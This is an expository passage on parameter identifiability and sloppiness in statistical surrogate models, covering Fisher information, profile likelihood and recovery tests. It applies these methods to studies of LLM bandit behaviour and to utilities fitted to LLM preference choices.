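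This can happen because halving every axis of the ellipsoid halves every confidence interval but leaves the ratio between the longest and shortest axes unchanged. In the refusal example, a log of 4,000 similar prompts would have eigenvalues of 1,980 and 20 instead of 495 and 5. The standard deviation of b1 would fall from 0.32 to 0.16, but the ratio of the eigenvalues would remain about 100 to 1.

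Reducing sloppiness does not guarantee better estimates. For a model of six interacting genes, Chis and colleagues compared experiments chosen to minimise sloppiness with experiments chosen to maximise the smallest eigenvalue. The first set gave a ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ and a mean confidence interval of 22.8%. The second set left the model sloppier, with a ratio of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, but gave a narrower mean interval of 16.9%.

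Chis and colleagues also found that noisier data made their models sloppier. This is probably because the noise changed the fitted parameter values, at which they calculated the eigenvalues. Larger measurement errors alone would not have this effect, because doubling every error divides the whole matrix by four and leaves the ratio of its eigenvalues unchanged.

Since then, proponents of sloppiness have accepted much of this argument. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), including Transtrum, say in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that it is incorrect to use sloppiness as a synonym for practical non-identifiability. They define sloppiness by the even spread of the eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale and identifiability by the eigenvalues' absolute size, so four combinations are possible. The table gives an example of each from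 the paper.

| | Some directions poorly determined | All directions well determined |
|---|---|---|
| **Sloppy** | The 48-parameter growth-factor model with its original data | The same model with simulated data from five specially chosen experiments |
| **Not sloppy** | A model in which one process is far faster than the rest, so that the details of the fast process hardly matter | A reduced version of the growth-factor model with 18 parameters |

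(Whether the five experiments would work as well on real cells is a separate question, because the model may be wrong under the new conditions.)

Both boundaries in the table are conventions. White and colleagues call the 18-parameter model not sloppy because its eigenvalues span a little under four orders of magnitude, but Chis and colleagues might disagree. White and colleagues count a direction as identifiable when its eigenvalue is above about 1, which for logarithms of parameters corresponds to an uncertainty of about a factor of 2.7. If the same boundary applied to the refusal surrogate, its smallest eigenvalue of 5 would be above it, yet the interval for b1 could still include zero. An operator who wants to know the effect of danger should therefore look at that interval, whatever label the model receives.

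### Why the spectrum depends on units

A change of units can make a model look sloppy or stop it looking sloppy. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz, which multiplies the corresponding row and column of the Fisher information matrix by 1,000 without changing any prediction. White and colleagues state the general rule. If new parameters φ replace θ, the matrix becomes

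F_φ = AᵀF_θ A, where A = ∂θ/∂φ.

With a suitable choice of φ, the eigenvalues can take any positive values.

Suppose the operator rescales the danger rating in the refusal log so that its standard deviation is 100 instead of 1. The slope b1 becomes 100 times smaller, and every predicted chance of refusal stays the same. But the ratio of the eigenvalues changes from about 1:100 to about 1:250,000, which makes the surrogate very sloppy by the rule of thumb.

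The operator can also remove the spread in eigenvalues by changing the parameters to the sum b1 + b2 and one tenth of the difference b1 − b2, which gives eigenvalues of 247.5 and 250. The standard deviation of b1 − b2 is still 0.63, so the change does not make danger and hostility easier to separate using the log. By contrast, no invertible change of parameters can make a zero eigenvalue positive, so structural non-identifiability does not depend on units.

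Researchers usually reduce the dependence on units by taking logarithms of the parameters, so that a change of 0.1 in the logarithm always means a change of about 10% in the parameter. Gutenkunst and colleagues did this, and they also tested one version of the 48-parameter model with every concentration and rate constant scaled to 1. Its eigenvalues still spanned five orders of magnitude. Logarithms are less useful for many behavioural surrogates, because a regression coefficient may be zero or negative. Standardising the inputs, as in the refusal log, is a reasonable alternative, but it is still a choice of scale.

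Another approach measures the predictions themselves. Each set of predictions that a model can make is a point in a space with one axis per observation. Together these points form a surface, whose width in each direction does not depend on how the model is parameterised. Transtrum and colleagues report that the surfaces of sloppy models have widths that shrink by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next. They call this shape a hyper-ribbon, because a ribbon is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. If a width is far below the measurement noise, the corresponding combination of parameters can vary without limit and the model still fits the data. When the parameters are logarithms, the square roots of the eigenvalues usually approximate these widths.

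*The Geometry of Sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2018) makes the role of units explicit by defining sloppiness as a comparison between two distances. One is how different two parameter settings look in noisy data, and the other is a reference distance between the settings themselves. The usual ratio of eigenvalues assumes ordinary straight-line distance as the reference and considers only extremely small changes. A researcher who reports that ratio has therefore decided what counts as an equally large change in two different parameters.

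Multiscale sloppiness extends the analysis to large parameter changes. At a chosen distance from the fitted setting, it compares the parameter change that alters the predicted data most with the one that alters them least. For example, if predictions depend only on θ² and the fit is at θ = 1, a comparison at a distance of 2 finds the equivalent setting θ = −1. The Fisher information matrix and the rank test both miss this setting because they consider only small changes around the fit.

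Sensitivities depend on the choice of parameters, and the method in *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) uses this by searching for explicit formulas that turn the original parameters into new ones with more even sensitivities. The formulas can show which combinations of the original parameters the data determine, but they add no information about the original parameters.

### Sloppiness in neural networks

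A surrogate may be a small neural network, and a network's weights can change in many directions with little effect. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) reports such directions in image classifiers and in models of nerve cells and fly embryos. It concludes that systems with widely varying parameters can all be very close to optimal.

Near-symmetries in neural networks partly explain their near-zero Hessian eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, begin with a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the output unchanged, the same redundancy that lets analysts rotate the skills behind benchmark scores. In their example, with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues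 are exactly zero.

Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function between the layers, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kühn and Rosenow introduced this function gradually. Twenty eigenvalues stayed at zero, because multiplying the weights entering a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number still doesn't change the network's output. Nearly all of the other 380 became small but positive, so the corresponding directions changed from structurally non-identifiable to sloppy.

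They found a similar division in a network with 410,880 weights trained to classify small photographs. Its linear counterpart predicted only about 900 directions of high curvature, and the measured curvature largely matched this prediction. But they had first evened out the variation in the main components of the images. With the original images, the boundary between the two groups of eigenvalues was more gradual. With the evened-out images, the network seems closer to the table's "not sloppy" row, since it has a clear gap between stiff and flat directions.

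The same network can be sloppy on one task and not on another, depending on the data. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) trained a network with 7,154 parameters on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and estimated the Fisher information matrix from the gradients. The matrix's eigenvalues fell rapidly for real digits, but hardly at all when the labels or the images were random.

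A zero eigenvalue in a network does not always mean an exact redundancy, and neither does low rank at a single point. *Dead Directions* (2026) points out that the error stays exactly constant along some of these directions but changes at high order along others.

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) studies the predictions of networks instead of their weights. It builds on experiments that recorded the predictions of many networks throughout training. The networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights and differed in design and training method. A two-dimensional map preserved about 71% of the structure of distances between these predictions, and a 50-dimensional map preserved 98%. During training, the networks had all moved along much the same hyper-ribbon.

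In a model of a cell, the ribbon is narrow because the equations cannot produce a wide range of behaviour. That explanation fails for large networks, which can fit even random labels. Mao and colleagues argue that the task keeps the ribbon narrow, and they derive the conditions mathematically for linear models. Three quantities control the number of dimensions:

- how quickly the eigenvalues of the input data's correlation matrix decay
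- how large the true weights are compared with the random starting weights
- how long training lasts

When the starting weights are small compared with the true ones, the training path depends mostly on the task, and the ribbon usually has few dimensions. Large starting weights spread the paths out. The proofs do not cover deep networks, but the linear models in the experiments followed a ribbon similar to that of the deep networks.

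If a researcher trains a network surrogate several times on the same record, the copies may make very similar predictions on inputs like those in the record even though their weights differ. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the data have determined the weights. The copies may still disagree on other inputs, because their similarity reflects the training task and not a limit on what the networks can compute.

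## How are these problems diagnosed in practice?

Researchers diagnose identifiability problems with a series of tests. The least demanding tests need no data, and the most demanding repeat the whole analysis on simulated data. A surrogate can pass an early test but fail a later one.

### Rank tests, repeated fits and eigenvalues

Researchers first run the rank test, either numerically, at chosen parameter values, or symbolically, with the derivatives left as formulas. If the rank is too low, the combinations of columns that cancel out show which parameters are involved. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, give an example from a model of signalling inside cells with seven unknowns and two measured outputs. When they expressed the unknowns as logarithms, one redundant direction had an entry of +1 for the initial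 amount of a protein, −1 for a rate constant and for two scaling factors, and 0 for the other three unknowns. Doubling the initial amount while halving the rate constant and both scaling factors therefore leaves both outputs unchanged.

The rank test does not account for noise or the amount of data. The refusal surrogate would have full rank even if the two ratings had a correlation of 0.9999.

The next step is to fit the surrogate many times from different starting values. If the fits reach the same likelihood with different parameter values, the data cannot distinguish those values. If they reach different likelihoods, some searches stopped at a local optimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. This is a fault in the search and is not evidence about identifiability.

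When researchers fit models of learning, the search can get stuck at a local optimum. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that fitting a wide range of these models is a non-convex problem. In the worst case, the time needed to guarantee the best fit can grow exponentially with the number of trials. They compared methods that search from five starting points with a relaxed version of the problem that has no inferior local optima. The relaxed version allows every fit that the original allows, as well as others, so its best likelihood is an upper limit for the original. If a researcher's fit comes close to that limit, little improvement is possible.

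Getting the same estimates from repeated fits does not show that the data determine the parameters precisely. The likelihood of the refusal surrogate has a single peak, so every search ends at the same b1 and b2, however wide their intervals are. The small eigenvalue calculated earlier does reveal the problem, but eigenvalues describe only the curvature of the likelihood at the best fit, and its shape may be different further away.

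### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood follows one parameter over its whole range. The operator fixes b1 at a series of values, refits b0 and b2 at each of them, and records the best log-likelihood attainable. The 95% interval for b1 contains every value at which this log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. (The number is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.)

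If the profile never falls by 1.92 in one direction, the data do not limit the parameter in that direction. Without a penalty on large coefficients, the coefficient for Qwen2.5-32B, the LLM that never refused, would have such a profile.

Refitting the other parameters is essential. Varying b1 while holding b2 at its best-fit value gives a slice through the likelihood, which can be far too narrow. Suppose the operator raises b1 by 0.5 from the best fit. With b2 held fixed, the log-likelihood falls by 250 × 0.5²/2, or about 31, which seems to rule out the new value. Refitting b2 lowers it by 0.49, which offsets most of the change in b1. The log-likelihood is then only 1.2 below its maximum, so the new value of b1 lies inside the 95% interval.

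The curvature along the slice is 250, which gives an interval of ±1.96/√250, or about ±0.12. The curvature of the profile is 250 − 245²/250 = 9.9, which gives an interval of about ±0.62. The slice interval is correct only if the operator already knows b2.

Established methods can produce a similar error. In the cell-signalling model, profile likelihoods bounded three of the seven unknowns and were flat for the other four. Wang and Hao also tried two older methods that assess some parameters while fixing or excluding others. One classed two of the four unbounded unknowns as estimable, and the other classed three.

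Profiles take a lot of computation because each point requires a new fit, and any of those fits can get stuck at a local optimum. The threshold of 1.92 is also a large-sample approximation. Wang and Hao warn that it may be unreliable when the model has many other parameters relative to the amount of data.

### Posterior sampling

In a Bayesian analysis, the prior distribution describes which parameter values the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. Combining it with the likelihood gives the posterior distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods draw a large sample of parameter settings from the posterior. If the prior for the refusal surrogate is nearly flat, the sampled values of b1 and b2 will have a correlation of about −0.98, and a plot of one against the other will show a long, thin ridge. The sample also shows curved ridges and separate clusters, which a table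 of intervals would not show.

The main warning signs are a posterior almost as wide as the prior and chains that settle on different parameter values. The second sign can be hard to interpret because samplers often fail to converge in weakly constrained directions even when the posterior is well defined.

Wang and Hao point out that a bounded prior makes every interval finite, whatever the data contain. A researcher should therefore rerun the analysis with a wider prior. If the interval also widens, the prior was determining its width.

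In simulations of a two-option task, Zhu and colleagues found that posterior sampling recovered the parameters slightly better than the other methods. But their prior was the distribution from which they had drawn the true parameters, an advantage that researchers studying a real AI system do not have.

### Where the Fisher approximation gives wrong intervals

Profiles and posterior samples can take hours for a large model, so many researchers calculate intervals from the Fisher information matrix instead. Wang and Hao examine when this shortcut fails. In a least-squares fit with errors of standard deviation 1, the curvature in a single parameter θ is

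Σ (∂f_i/∂θ)² + Σ r_i (∂²f_i/∂θ²),

where r_i is the gap between prediction i and the measured value. The first sum is the Fisher information. The second is a correction, which disappears if the model fits perfectly or if its predictions are linear in θ. In a stiff direction the first sum is large and the correction hardly matters. In a sloppy direction it can be the larger of the two.

Suppose a model predicts θ² and the only measurement is −0.5. The best fit is θ = 0, where the prediction's rate of change is zero, so the Fisher information is zero and the interval is infinite. Adding the correction, 0.5 × 2 = 1, gives an interval of ±1.96. The profile likelihood, which uses the whole curve, gives about ±1.23.

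Wang and Hao found errors of this kind in a six-parameter model of HIV infection, fitted to measurements of the virus in two patients' blood. For one patient, the Fisher intervals were 25 to 31 times as wide as those from MCMC. The correction brought them within about 2% of the MCMC widths. It had raised the smallest eigenvalue almost a thousandfold, which narrows an interval by a factor of about 32. For the other patient, the Fisher intervals were only 1% to 8% too wide. Both fits used the same model, so a researcher cannot judge the approximation from a surrogate's formula alone.

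Even the corrected curvature describes only the neighbourhood of the best fit. After removing the redundancy from the cell-signalling model, Wang and Hao found one parameter combination with positive corrected curvature, which counts as identifiable by their local criterion. But its profile likelihood flattened out on one side, so the 95% interval had no upper limit.

The refusal surrogate does not need the correction because it is a logistic regression. In such a model, the curvature at any parameter setting depends on the inputs and not on the recorded decisions, so it equals the Fisher information exactly. This is not true of models of learning, in which a parameter such as the learning rate enters the predictions nonlinearly.

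### Parameter recovery

Parameter recovery tests the whole fitting procedure on data with known parameters. The researcher chooses parameter values, simulates the surrogate's responses to the inputs used in the real study, fits the surrogate to those responses, and compares the estimates with the chosen values.

Suppose the operator sets both b1 and b2 to 0.2 and simulates many sets of refusals for the 1,000 logged prompts. The estimates of b1 will average about 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so roughly a quarter of them will be negative. The errors in the b1 and b2 estimates will also be strongly correlated.

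Researchers often summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated values, but that correlation depends on the range of values they simulate. If the true values of b1 have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimation error is 0.32, the correlation is about 0.95. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error is the same, the correlation drops to about 0.53, even though the estimates are just as precise. A researcher who expects chatbots to differ by about 0.2 should therefore simulate differences of that size.

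Recovery can succeed for some parameter values and fail for others, so the simulations should cover the values the researcher reports. They should also use the same number of responses as the real study, since a procedure that works with 10,000 responses may fail with 100.

### Model recovery

Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to each simulated dataset and records which one a selection rule selects. A confusion matrix shows the results, with a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model that could be selected.

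The operator could use this test to compare a surrogate in which refusal depends only on danger with one in which it depends only on hostility. If both have a slope of 0.5 and the operator selects whichever fits better, the expected matrix for the 1,000 prompts is approximately as follows.

| Data simulated from | Danger surrogate selected | Hostility surrogate selected |
|---|---|---|
| Danger surrogate | 78% | 22% |
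| Hostility surrogate | 22% | 78% |

The selection rule therefore picks the wrong explanation in more than a fifth of the simulations, even though one of the two candidates is exactly right. An operator who considered the two equally likely beforehand should be only 78% confident in the selected explanation, and less if another explanation is possible.

Browning and Simpson (2022), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, carried out an experiment that amounts to one row of such a matrix. They simulated the growth of a tumour from a four-parameter model, added measurement noise and fitted several models with between two and eight parameters. They compared them using the Akaike information criterion,

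AIC = 2k − 2ℓ,

where k is the number of parameters, ℓ is the maximum log-likelihood and a lower score is better. At a realistic level of noise, the fitted curves were visually indistinguishable, and AIC could separate only the eight-parameter model from the rest. That model probably stood out because of the penalty, which is 8 points higher for eight parameters than for four. Browning and Simpson add that selection by AIC ignores the question a researcher wants to answer. A simple curve may score well but have no parameter for the mechanism of interest.

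### Learning rate and sensitivity

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards and must learn from experience which is best. Psychologists have long used these tasks to study how people balance exploration (trying uncertain options) against exploitation (taking the option that looks best). Researchers now also give bandit tasks to language models.

A common surrogate for this behaviour is Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value Q(a) for each option a. After choosing a and receiving a reward r, it makes the update

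Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

Each update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way to the reward, where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. With two options, the softmax rule with sensitivity β gives option A the probability s(β(Q(A) − Q(B))).

Suppose both values start at zero and the agent has chosen only A, receiving a reward of 1 each time. After n rewards, Q(A) is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, so the log-odds of choosing A again are β(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ). The table compares a slow learner that follows its estimates closely with a faster learner that follows them loosely.

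| Rewards from A | Log-odds, α = 0.1 and β = 5 | Probability of A | Log-odds, α = 0.25 and β = 2 | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.96 | 1.89 | 0.87 |

After one reward, the predictions are identical because the log-odds are αβ, which is 0.5 for both learners. After two rewards, the predictions differ by about 0.015, and a researcher would need around 3,500 choices made at that point to tell the learners apart with reasonable confidence. After ten rewards, a few dozen choices would be enough. The parameters are therefore identifiable in principle, but a short task cannot separate them.

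Zhu and colleagues explain this pattern with a formula. In their version of the model, in which the values of unchosen options also fade, a reward received k trials before the latest one contributes αβ(1 − α)ᵏ to the value that determines the next choice. Here αβ sets the immediate effect of a reward, and 1 − α sets how quickly that effect fades. A reward from five trials earlier contributes 0.30 for the slow learner and 0.12 for the fast one. Data that show the influence of older rewards can therefore separate α from β.

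### Comparing language models with humans

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a richer surrogate of this kind. They tested three basic LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3) and three that can reason at length before answering (o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-R1). The LLMs played two games for which data from human players already existed. One had two options with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds, and the other had four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds.

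The surrogate keeps an estimated value Q(a) and an uncertainty S(a) for each option. The probability of choosing a is proportional to

exp(β[Q(a) + φS(a) + ρR(a)]),

where R(a) is 1 if the agent chose a in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The parameter φ is a bonus for uncertain options, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as directed exploration. A low β means random exploration, and ρ is a bonus for repeating the last choice.

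Fixing the learning rule in advance avoids the trade-off between learning rate and sensitivity. The rule is a Kalman filter, a formula that updates the estimates with a learning rate that falls as uncertainty falls. In the two-option game, the chosen settings give rates of 0.91, 0.48 and 0.32 for the first three rewards from an option. These rates are the same for every agent, so if an LLM in fact learned more slowly, the difference would have to appear in the fitted values of β, φ or ρ.

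Their identifiability proof is a form of the rank test. The exponent is a weighted sum of Q, S and R, with weights β, βφ and βρ. Only differences between options affect the choice, so they subtract one option's features from those of the others and stack the results for every round in a matrix. If its columns are linearly independent, no other set of weights gives the same probabilities. They argue that the columns are almost always independent because each new reward changes the estimates.

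The argument is sound for the weights, but φ and ρ are those weights divided by β. If β is zero, φ and ρ have no effect on behaviour, and if β is close to zero, a small error in β causes a large error in both. Like any rank test, the proof also doesn't show how precise the estimates will be. An agent that mostly chooses high-value options will remain uncertain about the others, so Q and S may be strongly correlated, as danger and hostility are in the refusal log.

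Zhang and colleagues checked precision with a recovery test. They simulated 100 participants in the 300-round game, with parameters drawn from distributions matched to the human estimates, and fitted the surrogate with the same Bayesian method they used for the real data. The table shows the results for the group averages.

| Parameter | True average | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity β | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.134 to 0.208 |
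| Uncertainty bonus φ | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.831 to 0.914 |
| Repetition bonus ρ | 5.450 | 5.412 | 4.893 to 5.951 |

They also recovered the spread of each parameter across participants, with all six true values inside their intervals. This is a good result for a group of humans playing the long game, but it covers little of what they later reported about LLMs. The LLM data for that game came from 15 runs per condition, not 100. The simulated average for φ was positive, whereas the estimates for Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3 were negative. A test on a 300-round game also doesn't show that the parameters can be recovered from ten-round games.

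From these parameters, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering generally makes LLMs explore less randomly and pay more attention to uncertain options. With reasoning, some of the LLMs resembled the human players in the two-option game, but in the four-option game they still showed much less directed exploration than people. The LLMs' own temperature setting, which controls the randomness of their text, had no systematic effect on the fitted parameters. When the two-option game ran for 300 rounds, the estimates varied more in the early rounds and then stabilised. The early variation may reflect a change in behaviour or a shortage of data.

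Zhang and colleagues also compared several choice rules by how well each predicted agents left out of the fit. In the two-option game, the average log-probability per choice for GPT-4o-mini ranged only from −0.385 to −0.381 across four rules. For o3-mini at its higher reasoning setting, the rule with φ and ρ scored −0.229, but a rule that also accounts for total uncertainty scored −0.178. They nevertheless interpret φ and ρ for every agent, to compare all agents on the same scale. A confusion matrix for the four rules would show which of these differences are large enough to identify the rule behind the data.

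### Choices that are almost deterministic

Sensitivity (β) is especially hard to estimate when an agent almost always makes the same choice. Suppose one option's value exceeds the other's by 1, and the agent picks it 100 times out of 100. The log-likelihood is −0.67 at β = 5 and −0.005 at β = 10, and it approaches zero as β increases further. Because the curve is nearly flat above 5, the 95% interval runs from about 3.9 to infinity.

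A Bayesian fit will still give a finite answer. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 5, the posterior mean is about 4.5. If it is uniform between 0 and 50, the posterior mean is about 28.

This difficulty affects *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* by Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026). They had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a two-option game, with 200 runs of 100 trials for each combination of reward probabilities and text-sampling settings. When each option had a 25% chance of reward, the LLMs tended to settle on one and keep choosing it. At the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of unrewarded trials.

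Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model with the Q-learning update and softmax rule given above, limiting the sensitivity to values between 0 and 5. The estimated group averages were between 4.998 and 4.999 in every condition of this game. When one option paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, the averages were again above 4.98, except for Gemini-2.5 at its most random setting, where the average was about 0.93.

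They describe the values near 5 as genuine determinism rather than an effect of the limit. That is doubtful, at least for the game with equal options. With rewards counted as 1 and failures as 0, the value of an option that pays 25% of the time stays around 0.25. If the other option's value is zero, a sensitivity of 5 gives log-odds of 1.25, or a 78% chance of staying. To stay 97% of the time, the agent would need log-odds of about 3.5 and therefore a sensitivity of about 14, which is above the fit's limit.

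In the game with unequal options, the better option's value is around 0.75, and a sensitivity of 5 already gives a 98% chance of choosing it over an option valued at zero. Higher sensitivities can add only about 2.3 to the log-likelihood of a 100-trial run, so the likelihood is nearly flat in this region. A single run gives little information about where in the region the sensitivity lies, but 200 runs together can still push the group average to the upper limit.

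The narrow range near 5 does not mean that the sensitivity, β, is precisely known in either game. The limit on β may also affect the learning rates, because the two parameters trade off. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLMs learn slowly, with average rates between 0.09 and 0.33, but a higher limit could change those estimates. A recovery test would expose the problem, because agents simulated with sensitivities of 10 and 20 could not receive estimates above 5.

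The surrogate may also lack a parameter it needs. A repetition bonus, such as ρ in the model of Zhang and colleagues, could make an agent stay with one option even if its sensitivity to rewards were low. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices, and acknowledge that misspecification might explain the high sensitivities.

### What a passed recovery test does not show

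A recovery test uses data generated by the surrogate rather than the target system. A pass therefore shows that the procedure could recover the parameters if the target followed the surrogate, but it is not evidence that the target does so.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their surrogate may be misspecified for LLMs. They propose treating its coefficients as projections, meaning the parameter values that come closest to reproducing the observed choices, without assuming that an LLM decides the way the formula does. To test this view, they fitted the surrogate to three standard algorithms that do not follow it. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried options and always picks the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each option at random and picks the option with the highest draw. Epsilon-greedy picks the option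 that looks best, except in a fixed fraction of rounds, when it picks at random.

Several results support the projection view by showing that the fitted coefficients track real differences in behaviour. The uncertainty bonus φ was large for UCB, the sensitivity β was low for Thompson sampling, and the β estimated for epsilon-greedy fell as its fraction of random choices rose.

Other results show that the usual names for the coefficients can be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues increased UCB's bonus for rarely tried options, β fell. A lower β is usually interpreted as more random exploration, but UCB makes no random choices. The fitted repetition bonus ρ was also positive for all three algorithms, although none of them favours an option because it was chosen before. They repeat choices because the same option often remains the best after another reward. A positive ρ for an LLM could have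 the same cause.

A choice rule can predict an agent's choices well even when the agent does not follow that rule. In the two-option game, UCB's choices were easier to predict than those of any LLM or of the human players, with scores between −0.116 and −0.111 under all four choice rules, although UCB is known not to follow any of them.

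## Can an AI system's preferences or goals be recovered from its choices?

Utility functions fitted to an AI system's choices and reward functions fitted to its actions are both behavioural surrogates. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a reward function assigns one to each step an agent takes. Researchers often interpret these numbers as the system's preferences or goals.

### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

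To measure an LLM's preferences, researchers ask it to choose between two outcomes, repeat this for many pairs, and estimate a utility for each outcome. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of choosing x over y as s(u_x − u_y), which is the softmax rule for two options. The Thurstone model treats each utility as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the LLM picks the outcome with the higher draw. This gives

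P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

As with the softmax rule, the scale of the utilities is arbitrary. Their zero point is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the predictions. So the data can determine only how large one utility difference is compared with another. To compare differences across all the outcomes, the choices must also connect them. If an LLM never had to choose between a gift and a policy, a researcher could raise the utilities of all the policies by the same amount without changing the fit. And if the LLM always made the same choice when shown a given pair, the data would determine the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them.

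In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted the Thurstone model to the choices of 23 LLMs among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked each LLM which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowed only the answers A and B, and repeated the question ten times in each order. They used 8,965 pairs to estimate 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of preferences on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% when they fitted the model to random answers.

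As the LLMs' general capability increased, accuracy rose and preference cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) became rarer. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that LLMs have acquired coherent value systems, some of them alarming. The accuracy figure supports a narrower conclusion, because it measures only how often the fitted model predicts which outcome the LLM chose more often. This tests the order of the utilities much more than the distances between them. Many random pairs from such a varied list are probably also easy to predict.

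The best-known result in "Utility Engineering" is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper calculates exchange rates by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of saving N people from each country. The rates do not depend on the utilities' arbitrary zero and scale, but they are very sensitive to the slope a. Suppose that a is 0.2 for both countries, that b is 0.46 higher for Japan, and that every σ is 1. When the numbers of lives are equal, the LLM would choose the Japanese lives only 63% of the time, yet the exchange rate would be exp(0.46/0.2), or about ten to one. With a slope of 1, the same 63% would give a rate of 1.6 to one. A large exchange rate may therefore reflect a mild preference between countries in an LLM whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

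### Changes of wording, order and response format

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements in seven languages, with different phrasings and option labels, and with typing errors. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across these versions. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports larger changes for eight LLMs facing 18 dilemmas. Translating the dilemmas into English moved an LLM's choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average and reversed two to six of its choices. These findings are compatible, because utilities for hundreds of very different outcomes can correlate strongly even if the closer decisions change.

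The order of the options has a larger effect. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a fixed answer of A as indifference, and they average over the two orders, which gives a 50% preference for each option. They support this by showing that averaging improves held-out accuracy for many LLMs.

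But averaging would also help if an LLM had both a real preference and a bias towards the first option. Suppose the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the first option, and x has a utility 0.5 higher than y. The LLM would pick x 92% of the time when x came first and 18% when it came second, for an average of 55%. Without the bias it would pick x 62% of the time, so averaging makes the preference look weaker than it is. A surrogate with a separate parameter for position could estimate both effects from the choices made in the two orders. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* acknowledges a similar problem with matters of taste, such as names for a café. Claude Opus showed almost no overall preference, which could mean that it was indifferent or that it tended to choose the same position.

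A preference can disappear when a model is allowed to give a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from different countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o valued them equally. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it produced a ranking of countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer that they had an equal preference or that the answer depended on circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2% to 100% of the time.

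One reasonable argument for forced choice is that a neutral option can hide weak preferences. Someone who calls two wines equally good may still pick the same one 60% of the time. But such a weak tendency is poor evidence that an LLM would sacrifice one group of people for another. LLMs also don't always take a neutral option. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), they could toss a coin to decide between patients but very rarely did, far less often than human respondents.

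According to *GYROval* (2026), earlier studies disagree even about the direction of the effect of format. In one, choices looked close to random after researchers corrected for order and labels. In another, cultural differences became stronger when LLMs could answer freely. A third found fairly consistent answers across formats.

The results also depend on whether researchers ask about values or about actions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked 16 values by asking LLMs to choose between named values, and again by asking them to choose actions in dilemmas. The two rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For both LLMs, privacy ranked 14th when they chose between values and first when they chose actions. With only 16 values, unrelated rankings often have correlations of this size, so the rankings are better described as unrelated than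 as opposed.

### One utility function or several

Even when the format stays fixed, a single utility function may not describe an LLM's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven LLMs compare every pair of items in four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly all cases the LLMs violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain, and the violations persisted when the wording and order were held constant.

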